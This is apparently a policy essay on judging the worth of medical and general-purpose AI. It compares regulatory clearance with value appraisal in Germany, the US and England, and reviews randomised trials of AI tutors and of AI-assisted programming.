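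Epic's model estimated hospital patients' risk of sepsis. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues tested it on about 38,000 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. It missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis, although it raised alerts for 18% of all patients. About 7% of patients had sepsis, so among 1,000 patients the model would have raised 180 alerts, of which about 22 were right. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.63. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83.

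Watson for Oncology's recommendations matched those of local doctors in only 33% of cases in Denmark and 12% of stomach cancer cases in China. These agreement rates are weak evidence about Watson's worth either way. Doctors in China may have good local reasons to prefer other treatments, and a system that always agreed with its users would be no use to them.

Neither Watson nor Epic's model appears to have gone through FDA clearance, so neither shows that clearance lets useless AI through. Abulibdeh and colleagues describe Watson as cleared, but this seems to be a mistake, because IBM sold it as advice for doctors, outside the FDA's review. Epic's model appears to have had no clearance when Wong and colleagues tested it. Hospitals adopted it without an official finding on its safety or an independent appraisal of its value.

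Clearance might have helped. The FDA requires a score above 0.95, on the same scale, from software that moves suspicious scans up the queue. It might have accepted a lower score for predicting sepsis, which is harder, but it would at least have had reason to ask for test results, and 0.63 would have been difficult to defend. A check on accuracy before sale can catch a product that performs as badly as Epic's did, but not one like CAD, which marked real cancers without helping radiologists find more.

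## Whether a separate second judge corrects the first

The case for a separate value appraisal depends on how often the second body catches problems the first missed, and on how much delay and extra work it causes. Medicare failed to correct the first decision on computer-aided mammography, paying extra for it for years without good evidence that it helped patients. It did better with aducanumab, which it covered only for patients in trials. Germany, the United States and the United Kingdom separate the two decisions to different degrees, and Germany uses different arrangements for drugs and apps.

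### German ratings of new drugs

Germany clearly separates the two decisions for drugs. The European Medicines Agency assesses whether a drug is safe and effective enough to sell. Since 2011, a German law, AMNOG, has required most new drugs to then go through an "early benefit assessment", which compares them with the standard treatment in Germany. IQWiG usually analyses the company's evidence, and the Federal Joint Committee (G-BA), which represents insurers, doctors and hospitals, makes the decision. Only outcomes that matter to patients count, such as survival, symptoms, side effects and quality of life.

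The committee can give six ratings, according to *Results of health technology assessments of orphan drugs in Germany*. The counts in the table cover 216 assessments from 2011 to 2017 and come from a correction to Wieseler and colleagues' *New drugs* (2019).

| Added benefit | Meaning | Assessments |
|---|---|---|
| Major | A large and lasting improvement, such as much longer survival | 21 |
| Considerable | A marked improvement, such as relief from serious symptoms | 33 |
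| Minor | A modest improvement, such as fewer mild symptoms | 19 |
| Non-quantifiable | A benefit exists, but the evidence can't show how large it is | 16 |
| Not proven, or less benefit | The evidence shows no advantage over standard treatment, or shows that the drug is worse | The remaining 127 |

Scientific American puts the share of new drugs with no proven added benefit at 58%. Wieseler, who heads drug assessment at IQWiG, explained the result in IQWiG's *Early benefit assessment reveals weaknesses in the development of new drugs* (2019). Often no study had compared the new drug with standard treatment. In other cases, studies had used an unsuitable comparator, such as a drug that regulators had not approved for those patients. In fewer cases, a suitable study had found no clear advantage or disadvantage.

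"Not proven" therefore usually means nobody has made the right comparison. The rating still helps a doctor choosing between an old drug and a new one, because it shows that European approval is no reason to prefer the new one. But it doesn't produce the missing evidence. IQWiG found that companies rarely ran and published studies after approval, and that those studies rarely confirmed an added benefit. It wants companies to provide a proper comparison by the time a drug goes on sale.

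Newer figures are lower, but they count different things. The drug commission of the German medical profession (AkdÄ, 2026) reports that G-BA chose "not proven" in 46% of 1,238 procedures between 2011 and 2025. That total presumably includes orphan drugs, which treat rare diseases and can't normally receive this rating, because German law treats EU approval as proof of their added benefit.

vfa's *AMNOG in 10 Zahlen* (2025), from an association of drug companies, puts the share at 43% up to 2024, but counts each drug by its best rating. A drug that helps one group of patients and has no proven benefit in three others counts as a success. The association also describes the 43% as just as good as the comparator, which is too generous where nobody has made the comparison. Even by its count, the share without a proven benefit rose clearly in 2023 and 2024.

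The German assessors have been sceptical of drugs that regulators approved on trials without a comparison group. *Joint Clinical Assessment in the EU HTA Regulation* found 123 German assessments of 65 such medicines. In 79 of the assessments (64%), the assessors saw no proof of added benefit. They rated the benefit "non-quantifiable" in another 37, which companies often welcome in price negotiations because it could mean anything from a minor to a major benefit.

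### A lower price, but the same access

A poor rating doesn't take a drug off the German market. According to *Advancing early access policies for innovative cancer drugs*, insurers pay whatever price the company sets for a new drug from launch. G-BA rates the drug within six months, and then the insurers' national association negotiates a price with the company. If they can't agree, an arbitration board sets it. The company's price originally applied for 12 months, but since a 2022 law the negotiated price has applied from the seventh month. A drug without a proven added benefit should normally cost no more than its comparator.

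Patients therefore get new drugs quickly, and the second judgement mainly corrects what insurers pay. A company that dislikes the price can withdraw its drug, and some have. Otherwise, doctors can keep prescribing a drug even if nobody has shown that it has an advantage.

G-BA's *Geschäftsbericht 2025* (2026) puts the 2025 saving from these assessments at €12 billion. Such figures usually compare negotiated prices with launch prices, which can exaggerate the saving because a company that expects to bargain may start high. For example, a company that would have charged €70,000 for a year's treatment without negotiation might launch at €100,000 and settle for €60,000. The saving would appear to be €40,000 but would really be €10,000.

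The insurers aren't satisfied either. WIdO, the research institute of a large group of German health insurers, argues in *Arzneimittel-Kompass 2025* (2025) that companies increasingly get around the system, which lets them charge high prices even for drugs without a proven added benefit. Patented drugs accounted for 54% of drug costs in 2024 but only 7% of daily doses. New drugs would cost more than old ones under almost any system, so these figures don't show that the assessments have failed.

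### One agency for health apps

German doctors can prescribe certain health apps, known as DiGA, for conditions such as depression and back pain, and public insurers must pay for them. The Federal Institute for Drugs and Medical Devices (BfArM) decides which apps qualify. An app must already have a CE mark. BfArM then checks matters such as data protection and looks for evidence of "positive care effects", which can be medical benefits or improvements in care that matter to patients, such as help with following a treatment plan.

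BfArM normally decides within three months, according to Service Bremen, a government portal. If the evidence is sufficient, BfArM lists the app permanently. If the evidence is promising but incomplete, it can list the app provisionally, normally for a year, while the company runs a comparative study.

*Provisional Listing of Digital Healthcare Applications Digas Improves Patients' Access to Healthcare* examined 69 apps listed by early 2025. Twelve went straight to a permanent listing and 57 started provisionally. Of those 57, 19 still had to submit data to BfArM. Of the other 38, about 28 became permanent and ten left the list.

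Sanolabs' *Why German Statutory Health Insurers Reimburse Digital Health Applications* reports that the list contained 58 apps by the end of 2025, 48 of them permanent. Its figures come from *DiGA-Report 2025* (2026), published by SVDGV, which represents the makers of all the listed apps. KPMG's *Digital therapies snapshot, 2nd half of 2025* counted five new apps, two conversions to permanent status and three removals in those six months.

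This record can sound like a success or a failure, depending on the denominator. Only 12 of the 69 apps, or 17%, had sufficient proof when they entered. By early 2025, 40 had it, which is 58% of all the apps but 80% of the 50 with a final outcome. According to heise online's *Insurers critique high costs and low benefits of prescription apps*, insurers say that only half of the apps listed so far deliver the promised benefits. The industry prefers to cite the success rate of provisional apps, which it puts at about 70%.

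The insurers have a stronger complaint about price. A company can charge what it likes for an app's first year, even if it hasn't proved that the app has a benefit. Heise online reports that the six most expensive apps were all provisional, and that two of them later left the list because their makers couldn't show a positive effect. After the first year, negotiated prices apply, and these have generally been well below what companies first charged. osna.fm's *Why Only One in Five Digital Health Tools Prove Their Worth* quotes a leader of the insurers' association who acknowledges that more than half of the trial apps went on to prove their value, but objects that most still enter without proof.

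BfArM's record suggests that a deadline may matter more than a second institution. BfArM accepted apps on incomplete evidence and later dropped about a quarter of those it had finished reviewing, while in the United States some cancer drugs without a survival benefit kept their provisional approval for years. But the apps face an easier test than German drugs do, because a company can compare its app with no app, for example by using patients on a waiting list. An app for depression could therefore pass without being any better than a self-help book.

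The rules became stricter in February 2026. Covington's *Germany changes rules for digital health applications* (2026) explains that makers must now report how long and how often patients use an app, as well as measurable benefits in everyday care. Time spent using an app is a poor guide to benefit on its own, because patients may stop when they recover. The benefit data will be hard to interpret without a comparison group, since many people with depression or back pain improve anyway.

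### Payment after clearance in the United States

Abulibdeh and colleagues say that American payers cover cleared AI devices whether or not there is evidence on patients' outcomes. They argue that this rewards companies for getting clearance and gives them little reason to run trials. The claim is too broad, because Medicare usually pays a hospital a fixed sum for a patient's whole stay, so software used during the stay brings in no extra money. The hospital decides whether to buy the software, but nobody has to appraise it first.

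In 2020 Medicare agreed to pay hospitals up to $1,040 per patient for using Viz.ai's stroke software, its first add-on payment for AI under a scheme for new technology. To qualify, a technology normally had to be new, too expensive for the standard payment to cover, and a "substantial clinical improvement". Medicare accepted evidence that the software led to faster treatment. A randomised trial three years later was too small to show any effect on disability. Medicare therefore considered clinical benefit, but it relied on a surrogate endpoint, much as the FDA had.

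The add-on payment covered at most 65% of the estimated cost per patient, so hospitals should still have had a reason to ask whether the software was worth buying. That reason is weaker for a busy hospital that pays a flat subscription. If the subscription costs $26,000 a year, 25 payments at the maximum amount cover it, and any further payments that year are profit.

From the 2021 fiscal year, devices with the FDA's "breakthrough" designation could qualify for the add-on without showing a substantial clinical improvement. The FDA gives this designation, often before the main trial, to devices that may treat or diagnose serious diseases better than existing options. In January 2021 CMS issued a rule that would have removed the second judgement almost entirely, by making Medicare cover every breakthrough device for up to four years from the day the FDA authorised it.

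CMS repealed the rule in November 2021, before it took effect. It objected that the FDA didn't require makers to test these devices in Medicare patients, and that Medicare might be unable to end coverage quickly if a device turned out to be harmful. A replacement scheme introduced in 2024 can take about five devices a year, and each maker must agree to a plan for filling gaps in the evidence. The pathway CMS proposed in August 2026 is also stricter than the repealed rule, because it depends on agreed outcomes in trials.

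CMS took another approach in December 2025, when it announced ACCESS, a payment model for technology-supported care of chronic conditions such as high blood pressure and depression. Medicare pays the organisation providing the care in full only if enough patients meet health targets. This could spare Medicare from appraising every app in advance. But it also gives providers a reason to choose patients who are likely to improve anyway, and they could meet their targets with software that contributed nothing.

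### Delay and conflicting verdicts

Before England changed its process, patients typically waited about 90 days between the MHRA authorising a drug and NICE issuing guidance on it, according to NICE's *Same time decisions on licensing and value*. To see when such a wait is worthwhile, suppose ten new drugs arrive in a year. Each would go to 400 patients a month at an extra cost of £10,000 per patient. Five add 0.5 QALYs per patient, and the other five add nothing.

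During a three-month delay, 6,000 patients miss the useful drugs, and together they lose 3,000 QALYs if they can't start treatment later. The delay also saves the NHS £60 million, which would buy 2,400 QALYs elsewhere at £25,000 each, so the net loss is 600 QALYs. Refusing the five useless drugs saves £240 million a year, enough to buy 9,600 QALYs.

The second judgement is clearly worth the wait in this example, but that depends on how good the useful drugs are. If they added two QALYs per patient, the delay would lose a net 9,600 QALYs, as much as refusing the useless drugs saves in a year. Each drug is delayed only once, though, while the saving continues for as long as doctors would have prescribed the useless ones. The example also assumes that NICE can tell the useful drugs from the useless ones. Germany avoids the delay by paying from launch, so its insurers pay for the useless drugs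 during the assessment.

Two bodies may also reach different verdicts. *A comparative analysis of health technology assessment decision-making for cancer drugs* compared 171 uses of cancer drugs that both Germany's G-BA and England's NICE assessed between January 2020 and June 2025. G-BA found no added benefit in 70 of them, while NICE refused only 16. NICE therefore recommended at least 54 of the 70 uses in which G-BA found no added benefit.

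Much of this conflict arises because the two agencies answer different questions. G-BA's rating doesn't depend on price, whereas NICE can recommend a drug that is no better than the old one if the company makes it cheap enough. Germany's special rule for orphan drugs also contributes. Only six of the 40 orphan uses got a negative rating, compared with 64 of the other 131.

The study also suggests that the two countries duplicate much work. Randomised trials informed 138 of the German assessments and 131 of the English ones, and many must have been the same trials. Yet the risk of bias was rated low in 129 German assessments, compared with 92 English ones. Joint assessments under the EU's HTA Regulation should reduce this repetition among member states, but NICE is outside that system.

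None of these comparisons can isolate the effect of separating the two judgements, because the systems differ in other ways. German insurers negotiate prices together after a drug has gone on sale, NICE works to an explicit price per QALY, and Medicare isn't allowed to use such a threshold. A negative rating in Germany, a refusal in England and the removal of an app are also different events, so their rates can't show which system catches the most mistakes. A more informative test would be whether patients are healthier, or get more for the same money, where a second body judges worth. The German ratings don't measure that, but they show that when an assessor asks for a comparison with existing care, the regulator's evidence often doesn't contain one.

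### Sharing evidence without merging the decisions

Since April 2026 the MHRA and NICE have offered companies an "aligned pathway" for new medicines, publishing their decisions at the same time. NICE (2026) says its assessment begins about eight months before the expected authorisation. According to *Get medicines to NHS patients earlier via the MHRA-NICE aligned pathway* (2026), the pathway is optional, and a company may have to apply to NICE before it applies to the MHRA. Each body still applies its own standards and makes its own decision. NICE can publish draft guidance before the licence is in place, but the final version requires the licence.

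The government expects the pathway to get medicines to patients three to six months sooner. NICE will sometimes waste work, because the MHRA may refuse a drug or license it for fewer patients than expected. The pathway also will not speed up disputes about a drug's worth, such as the one over lecanemab.

Joint scientific advice addresses an earlier cause of delay. Companies design trials for the regulator and then find that NICE needs something else. A company can now ask both bodies for advice two to five years before it expects a licence, ideally before it settles the design of its main trial. It makes one payment, attends one meeting and receives one report within 18 weeks of submitting its documents. Fees are about 25% lower than for the previous joint service, and 40% lower for small and medium-sized companies.

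Suppose a company plans to test a cancer drug against a placebo and measure how long patients live without the cancer growing. The MHRA might accept this, but NICE would want to know whether patients live longer or better than they do on current NHS treatment. If the company hears this early enough, it can use current treatment as the comparator, follow patients for longer and ask them to fill in the EQ-5D questionnaire. One trial could then serve both decisions. Where the MHRA and NICE need different evidence, they are supposed to explain the company's options in their report.

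Advice can't remove every conflict, because standard treatment may change during a five-year trial. Officials who helped design a trial may also be reluctant to call it inadequate later, which puts their independence at some risk. That seems less serious than finding out after the trial that nobody measured the right outcome. The MHRA and NICE can each still reject a drug that the other supports, the MHRA by refusing a licence and NICE by declining to recommend NHS funding. It is too early to say how well the service works.

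### AI in the NHS

The aligned pathway covers medicines, so AI devices don't benefit from it. NICE assesses some of them separately. In *NICE Evaluations of AI and Digital Technologies*, Harmala, Unwin and colleagues counted 33 evaluations since 2010, covering 236 digital products. Six evaluations were unfinished, and 23 of the 27 published ones recommended early or routine access to at least some of the products. The most common essential gap was in evidence of effectiveness. It appeared in 15 evaluations, because studies hadn't compared the product with standard care or hadn't lasted long enough.

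The 85% recommendation rate may make NICE look more lenient than it is, because an evaluation can cover several products and recommend only one. Most of the 33 evaluations also used NICE's process for products with immature evidence, which can lead to conditional use without requiring the NHS to pay. A new programme will give NICE more influence over a small selection of high-impact devices and digital tools, because a positive appraisal will bring payment across the NHS, as it does for medicines.

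In September 2026, the MHRA's National Commission, an independent group led by NHS doctors, recommended changes to the first decision. Its main proposal is staged authorisation, which *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) compares to a learner driver's L-plates. Hospitals would use a new AI product under close supervision, and the MHRA would grant fuller authorisation once the product had performed safely in practice. The Commission also wants monitoring throughout the product's life, a public way to look up safety problems and stronger enforcement powers.

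HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* reports that many makers of AI software currently place it in the lowest risk class themselves, and that the Commission thinks some of these products need outside review. The Commission also recommends that contracts between makers and hospitals state who is responsible for controlling each risk. HTN also reports that 61% of respondents to the Commission's call for evidence considered the current requirements for clinical evidence insufficient. The call received 761 responses, according to the trade association techUK (2026), but people who answer such a call may be unusually concerned about the subject.

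The Commission insists in its foreword to MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026) that any technology "has to prove its worth". Its proposals would make the MHRA consider more evidence about benefit, but would not require it to decide whether a product was good value. The government accepted all 44 recommendations in October, according to MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI* (2026).

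Staged authorisation could give AI developers a similar advantage to the one drug companies get from joint advice. If the MHRA and NICE agreed on what data they needed before the supervised stage began, one study could inform both decisions. Hospitals would have to compare the product with their existing care during that stage, because monitoring alone could show that the software still read scans accurately, but not that patients were better off with it.

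## Whether the worth of an AI system can be measured

Health technology assessment (HTA) works best on a product that stays the same, has a stated use and replaces a known kind of care. Some medical AI fits that description, and assessors can treat it much like any other diagnostic test. A general-purpose model doesn't fit it at all. Researchers have still measured what such models are worth for particular uses in schools, universities and software projects, but their results depend heavily on how people use the AI and can go out of date within months.

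### Product, use and comparator

NICE commissioned a report from the University of Sheffield on how well its methods would work for newer kinds of AI. *Frontier artificial intelligence and health technology assessment* (Hill, Pulsford and colleagues, 2026) defines "frontier AI" as any AI whose effects depend on how its users set it up and which can change in important ways after they start using it, whereas most people use the term for the most capable models of the day. Its example of AI outside this definition is a chest X-ray tool that runs on a hospital's own computers, flags a possible collapsed lung and seldom changes.

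| | Does the product stay the same? | Is its use stated? | Is the comparator known? |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray tool for collapsed lungs | Yes, apart from occasional labelled updates | Yes, one finding on one type of scan | Usually, radiologists working without it |
| AI tutor in a school | Partly, because the company can replace the model behind it | Partly, because pupils may ask for answers instead of help | Open to dispute: an ordinary lesson, other software or a human tutor |
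| General-purpose model | No | No, it has thousands of possible uses | It differs for each use, and people may already be using another model |

A hospital might use a general-purpose model as an assistant inits patient records, to summarise patients' histories and draft doctors' notes. The supplier can replace the model, and the hospital can change the assistant's instructions, the documents it draws on, or whether a doctor must approve each note. Any of these changes could make the notes better or worse, even if the version number stays the same. Hill and colleagues point out that assessors already face this problem with complex services, which hospitals deliver in different ways, but AI changes more often and less visibly.

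Even when an AI product doesn't change, it is hard to find a suitable comparison for it. According to Hill and colleagues, many studies of AI use old records that don't reflect the decisions doctors face, or compare one algorithm with another instead of with ordinary care. Some clinicians also use general chatbots without their employer's approval, so ordinary care may already include AI.

Suppose a trial finds that a note-writing assistant saves doctors an hour a day compared with typing. A hospital where half the doctors already use a free chatbot for their notes would save less time. It might still want the assistant, because it could then control where patients' data went and check the notes for mistakes. The hospital's real choice is between supervised and unsupervised AI, which a trial against typing doesn't compare.

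### Other hospitals and later stages of care

An X-ray tool can perform differently in a new hospital, but the assistant can do so for many more reasons. Its results depend on the quality of the local records, how well it connects to other software, and how much training and time staff have to check its output. Hill and colleagues want companies to state these conditions and then test them with NHS data. NICE does something similar when a drug trial took place in specialist centres, but local arrangements can determine most of the assistant's effect.

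An AI system can also save time in one place and create work in another. Suppose an assistant saves a doctor three minutes on each of 20 patients a day, an hour worth £100. If it also leads to one unnecessary £150 scan a day, the health service loses £50 a day. Even the £100 may not be a saving unless the doctor uses the hour to see more patients or the hospital pays for fewer hours. Hill and colleagues add that hospitals must keep paying to monitor such systems for as long as they use them.

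These effects are harder to trace when AI handles several consecutive steps. Hill and colleagues describe a system, studied in 500 online urgent-care consultations, that questions the patient, writes the notes, and proposes a diagnosis and treatment before a clinician reviews the case. If it misses a symptom at the start, every later step may be wrong. If each of four steps were right 95% of the time and errors were independent, all four would be right in only 81% of cases. Researchers therefore need to follow patients to the end and assess the clinician and the AI together, since the clinician may catch an error or may trust the AI too much to look for it.

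### What FDA-style approval requires

Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, examine the conditions that let the FDA do its job. They define "approval regulation" as a system in which a company must test its product and the regulator uses the results to decide whether the company may go ahead. It works for drugs largely because:

- the regulator can identify the product and the company responsible for it;
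- tests can detect the likely harms and estimate how often they occur;
- the regulator can see that the company has run the tests, and what they found;
- companies can't easily develop or sell a drug in secret;
- doctors, insurers and others outside the agency help to enforce the rules.

Carpenter and Ezell think the most capable AI models don't yet meet these conditions well, although they expect better testing and experience with lighter rules to help. They are mainly concerned with catastrophic harm, but their conditions are also relevant to measuring benefit, where the prospects are more mixed.

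Defining the product is as hard when measuring an AI system's benefits as when measuring its harms. Every pill of a drug contains the same molecule, so researchers can combine results from thousands of patients. But customers can retrain an AI model on their own data or connect it to other software, so a good result at one company may be poor evidence about another that bought the same model.

An AI system's benefits are easier to measure than its risks. The benefits that buyers pay for, such as better maths scores, are usually common and known in advance. Drug regulators have studied liver damage for decades and know how to look for it, but Carpenter and Ezell warn that nobody can assign reliable probabilities to some dangers of advanced AI, and that there may be others nobody has imagined.

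Detecting a rare harm can take a far larger sample than measuring a benefit. If a harm occurs once in 100,000 uses, testers need about 300,000 uses for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A trial that randomises pupils individually needs only about 500 of them for an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 0.25 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores are spread). A gain of that size would move a pupil from the middle of the class to about the 60th percentile. Trials can't measure every benefit, though. A scientific discovery that AI might make possible in five years is as hard to predict as a disaster.

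Seeing all the tests matters for judging benefit too, because a company could try its tutor in ten school districts and publish only the best result. Even the FDA struggles to get complete evidence. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to do further studies. Secret development is much less of a problem for judging benefit than for certifying safety. A hidden model can be dangerous, but a school can decline to buy a tutor whose maker won't show its results. A body that judges worth for buyers therefore needs less legal power than one that certifies safety.

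### An evidence ladder for AI

GRADE and the medical evidence hierarchy rank studies mainly by how well they show cause and effect. Studies of AI also need to be ranked by how closely the test resembles real use, because a well-randomised experiment can still take place in conditions that no school or office would reproduce.

| Rung | What researchers do | What it can show | What it leaves open |
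|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Score a model's answers to set questions | The model has the knowledge or skill for a task | Whether people get equally good answers from it and act on them |
| Controlled user study | Give people a task with or without AI, under supervision | AI can help people who use it as the researchers intend | Whether they would use it that way on their own |
| Field trial | Offer AI to some classes, clinics or workers, chosen at random | What happens on average when AI is available there, including to people who ignore it | What happens elsewhere, years later, or when everyone has it |
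| Effects at scale | Study whole school systems or industries as AI spreads | The total effect on results, costs and jobs | Often, whether AI caused the change |

*Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by people who work for Google, calls benchmarks a necessary starting point but not enough to establish how a model performs in practice. Test questions may have appeared in the model's training data, so a high score can reflect memorization. The paper recommends also having other AI models and human experts grade longer answers. This assesses the answers more fully but doesn't show what patients do after reading them.

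In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) had undergraduates learn about an unfamiliar topic and write an essay in supervised sessions, some with AI and some without. Those with AI wrote essays of similar quality but scored 0.27 SD higher on a test they then took unaided, and the gain lasted at least a week. *StudentBench* (2026) offers a more useful comparison because it randomly assigned students to AI tutors, human tutors or no tutoring. AI and human tutoring produced equivalent gains on material from the GRE, an American graduate admissions exam. However, students in a study have set aside time to be taught, so these results may not hold for students at home, who can close the program at any time.

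The GRE also shows why a successful trial may not predict effects at scale. A higher score helps an applicant partly by putting them ahead of others. If every applicant had the same tutor and improved by the same amount, they might all know more, but universities would have no more places to offer. Wide adoption could also bring benefits that a small trial misses, for example if schools had time to reorganise their teaching around the software.

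### Three trials of AI tutors

Three randomised trials that researchers reported in 2026 put AI tutors into ordinary teaching, with very different results.

| | Sierra Leone | Tennessee | University of Maryland |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI tutor | Gemini's Guided Learning | Khanmigo, part of Khan Academy | A chatbot based on GPT-4o and course materials |
| Students | 1,763 in junior secondary schools | Low-performing pupils in 18 middle schools | 2,379 undergraduates |
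| How they used it | In pairs, in lessons that teachers led | In daily remedial maths sessions | If and when they chose |
| Duration | Eight weeks per classroom | Two school years | One semester |
| Average effect of being offered it | +0.26 SD | +0.06 to +0.08 SD over a school year | −0.37 SD in matching courses, −0.29 SD in all courses |

Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports the Sierra Leone trial. The researchers randomly chose 24 of 48 maths classrooms to use Gemini in half of their lessons. Teachers set the goals, wrote the first prompts and led a discussion afterwards. Google was testing its own product, so it matters that an outside company wrote the tests and scored them without knowing which classes had used Gemini.

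The gain was equivalent to 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress in poorer countries, but the estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.03 to 0.49 SD. If the researchers had randomised the pupils individually, the interval would have been much narrower, roughly 0.17 to 0.35 SD. Pupils in the same class share a teacher, so 1,763 pupils in 48 classes provide much less information than 1,763 independent pupils would.

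Stronger pupils also gained more, with the effect growing by about 0.2 SD for each standard deviation in starting score. On that estimate, a pupil one standard deviation below average would have gained only about 0.06 SD. A government that mainly wanted to help struggling pupils might therefore value the tutor much less than the average gain suggests.

The Tennessee trial enrolled such pupils. Oreopoulos and Low (2026) found a small gain in *One Click Away*, similar to the gains from Khan Academy practice without AI. Pupils seldom used the AI tutor, and when they did, they rarely discussed the maths in any depth. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat, an education news organisation, that the tutor was ready for a keen student, but that "most students don't use it that way".

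Different comparison groups could explain part of the difference between the two trials. In Sierra Leone, the other classes had ordinary lessons, so the gain may have come partly from the tablets, the pair work or the structure of the lessons. A school that already has good maths software needs to know what AI adds to it. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (2026) describes an experiment better suited to that question, in which more than 6,000 pupils in the same Tennessee district were randomly assigned a maths program with or without AI support.

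In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Khan Academy's founder, Sal Khan, focuses on the Tennessee trial's estimated gain of 0.14 SD for a full year of active participation. That figure is useful to a school that can get its pupils to take part. A school that can't should expect a gain closer to the average of 0.06 to 0.08 SD, because it would also be paying for the pupils who ignore the software.

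Simply comparing pupils who use a tutor with those who don't is a less reliable way to measure the tutor's worth. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes a study of Goblins, an AI maths tutor, among 6,000 pupils in Arizona. Those who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 standard deviations higher than similar pupils who used it less or not at all, but this may be because they were keener on maths.

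### A large effect from a tutor few students used

The University of Maryland had its chatbot tested before offering it to all 40,000 students. Liu, Sweet and colleagues (*The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*) gave it to the classes of 15 instructors chosen at random from 30. Students in those classes got lower grades and participated much less in online quizzes, discussions and assignments. The estimated loss was more than twice as large for students whose parents hadn't been to college as for others. About 74% of requests to the chatbot were for information, explanations or solutions, and 11% were for practice or help preparing for tests.

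These results are weaker evidence against the chatbot than they seem, because few students used it. Bartanen (2026) points out in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?* that only about 15% of the students with access ever used the chatbot, and about 40% of those had only one session. At the end of the term, only two instructors had the chatbot set to guide students towards an answer instead of giving it to them.

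If the whole loss of 0.29 SD had fallen on the 15% who used the chatbot, they would have lost an average of nearly 2 SD each, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to about the 3rd percentile. An effect that large is hard to believe when many of them opened the chatbot only once. The University of Maryland's own summary, *Fall 2025 AI Research Study*, reports that the findings also held for students who never used it.

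Something else must therefore explain most of the effect. Perhaps some instructors taught differently once a chatbot was available, or students took its availability as permission to use other AI for their assignments. Chance is also a serious possibility, because the trial had only 30 instructors, who may differ in how strictly they mark. The estimate for all courses is not statistically significant by the usual standard. The trial is a reason for the university not to expect access alone to improve grades, but it is weak evidence that using the chatbot does harm.

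The university drew a similar lesson. It has kept the tool and now tells instructors to build it into their teaching as a supplement. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) offers some support for this. Where instructors designed the AI tools for their own classes, students scored 0.32 SD higher (interval 0.06 to 0.59), mostly in supervised pen-and-paper exams.

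In Sierra Leone, 69% of pupils in the Gemini classrooms used it for at least 12 hours, while most students in the Maryland trial never clicked the link to their AI tutor. The contrast suggests that teachers' involvement matters a great deal, although the trials differed in too many other ways to prove it. A single rating for "AI tutoring" would hide the difference between using a tutor in planned lessons and giving students a link to one.

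### Programmers who misjudged their own speed

In early 2025, METR, a research group that tests AI models, ran a trial with 16 experienced programmers working on large open-source projects they knew well. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each one. The programmers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%, but tasks took 19% longer when they could use it (confidence interval 2% to 39%). Afterwards, the programmers still believed that AI had saved them 20% of their time.

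This finding weakens the case for letting buyers judge worth, which depends on their being able to tell whether a product works. The programmers were experts using a tool in their own field, and on average they were wrong even about whether it saved time. A programmer may reasonably prefer a slower method that is less tiring, but an employer who relied on the programmers' impressions would have paid for a productivity gain that didn't exist.

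METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the original programmers returned, and AI now cut their time on tasks by an estimated 18%, with an interval from 38% less time to 9% more. For the new programmers, the estimated saving was 4%, with an interval from 15% less time to 9% more.

Both results are consistent with AI saving no time, but METR thought the true saving was probably larger than it had measured. Some programmers wouldn't join a trial that might require them to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who did join said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. Suppose AI halves the time for five of a programmer's ten tasks and makes no difference to the rest. If the programmer withholds those five, the trial will find no benefit. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made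 people less willing to do tasks without AI. In February 2026, it announced that it would change the trial's design.

### When the product changes before the results arrive

The first METR result is now mainly of historical interest, because programmers have much better tools. The tutor trials are going out of date too. Gemini changed from version 2.5 Pro to 3.0 Pro in the last three weeks of the Sierra Leone trial. Google published the results just over seven months after the first lessons. By the time Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues wrote their paper, Google had produced a safety report for Gemini 4. In the same autumn that researchers were testing the University of Maryland's chatbot with GPT-4o, the university's *AI Solutions Update* (2025) told staff that the university was preparing to move it to GPT-5.

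One reply is to assess how an AI system is used rather than a particular version of it. Google and Fab AI deliberately let teachers and pupils use the latest model, as any classroom would. This makes sense when the result depends mostly on people. Tennessee pupils seldom asked the tutor for help, and a more capable tutor wouldn't necessarily change that. METR's first result depended more on what the AI could do, so it was likely to become outdated quickly. But when results from different versions are pooled, a good average could mask a bad update. The published effect doesn't show whether pupils in Sierra Leone learned more with the old model or the new one.

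Another reply is to say in advance which changes would require a new assessment. Hill and colleagues want NICE to tie each recommendation to a version, a set-up and a use. NICE would review the recommendation if the AI took on a new role, served different patients, acted with less supervision or lost a safety control. Problems in practice, such as worse results for one group of patients, would also prompt a review. Hill and colleagues also want companies to explain beforehand how they will test expected updates, much as the FDA already allows makers of medical devices to do.

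It is hard to decide which changes should require a review. If every small update required one, suppliers would have a reason to make changes quietly, but if few updates did, the AI could drift a long way from what NICE assessed. NICE's guidance on new treatments has also often promised a review after a set period, but Hill and colleagues report that NICE carried out relatively few of these reviews. They consider review conditions moderately feasible and regard detailed plans for managing updates as a longer-term goal.

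Researchers could also run trials continuously. Google has said that the Sierra Leone trial is one of a series in several countries. In *Rapid Evaluation of the Impact of Gemini Guided Learning*, Khawar, Roman Munoz and Valdes Aspillaga (2026) registered a science trial in India in August. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) describes quick trials led by teachers, in which pupils revising for GCSE science exams used an AI tutor called Medly or revised as usual. The Medly group scored 0.33 standard deviations higher. But 31% of the pupils who took the first test didn't take the second, and dropout was higher in the group without Medly, so the two groups may no longer have been comparable.

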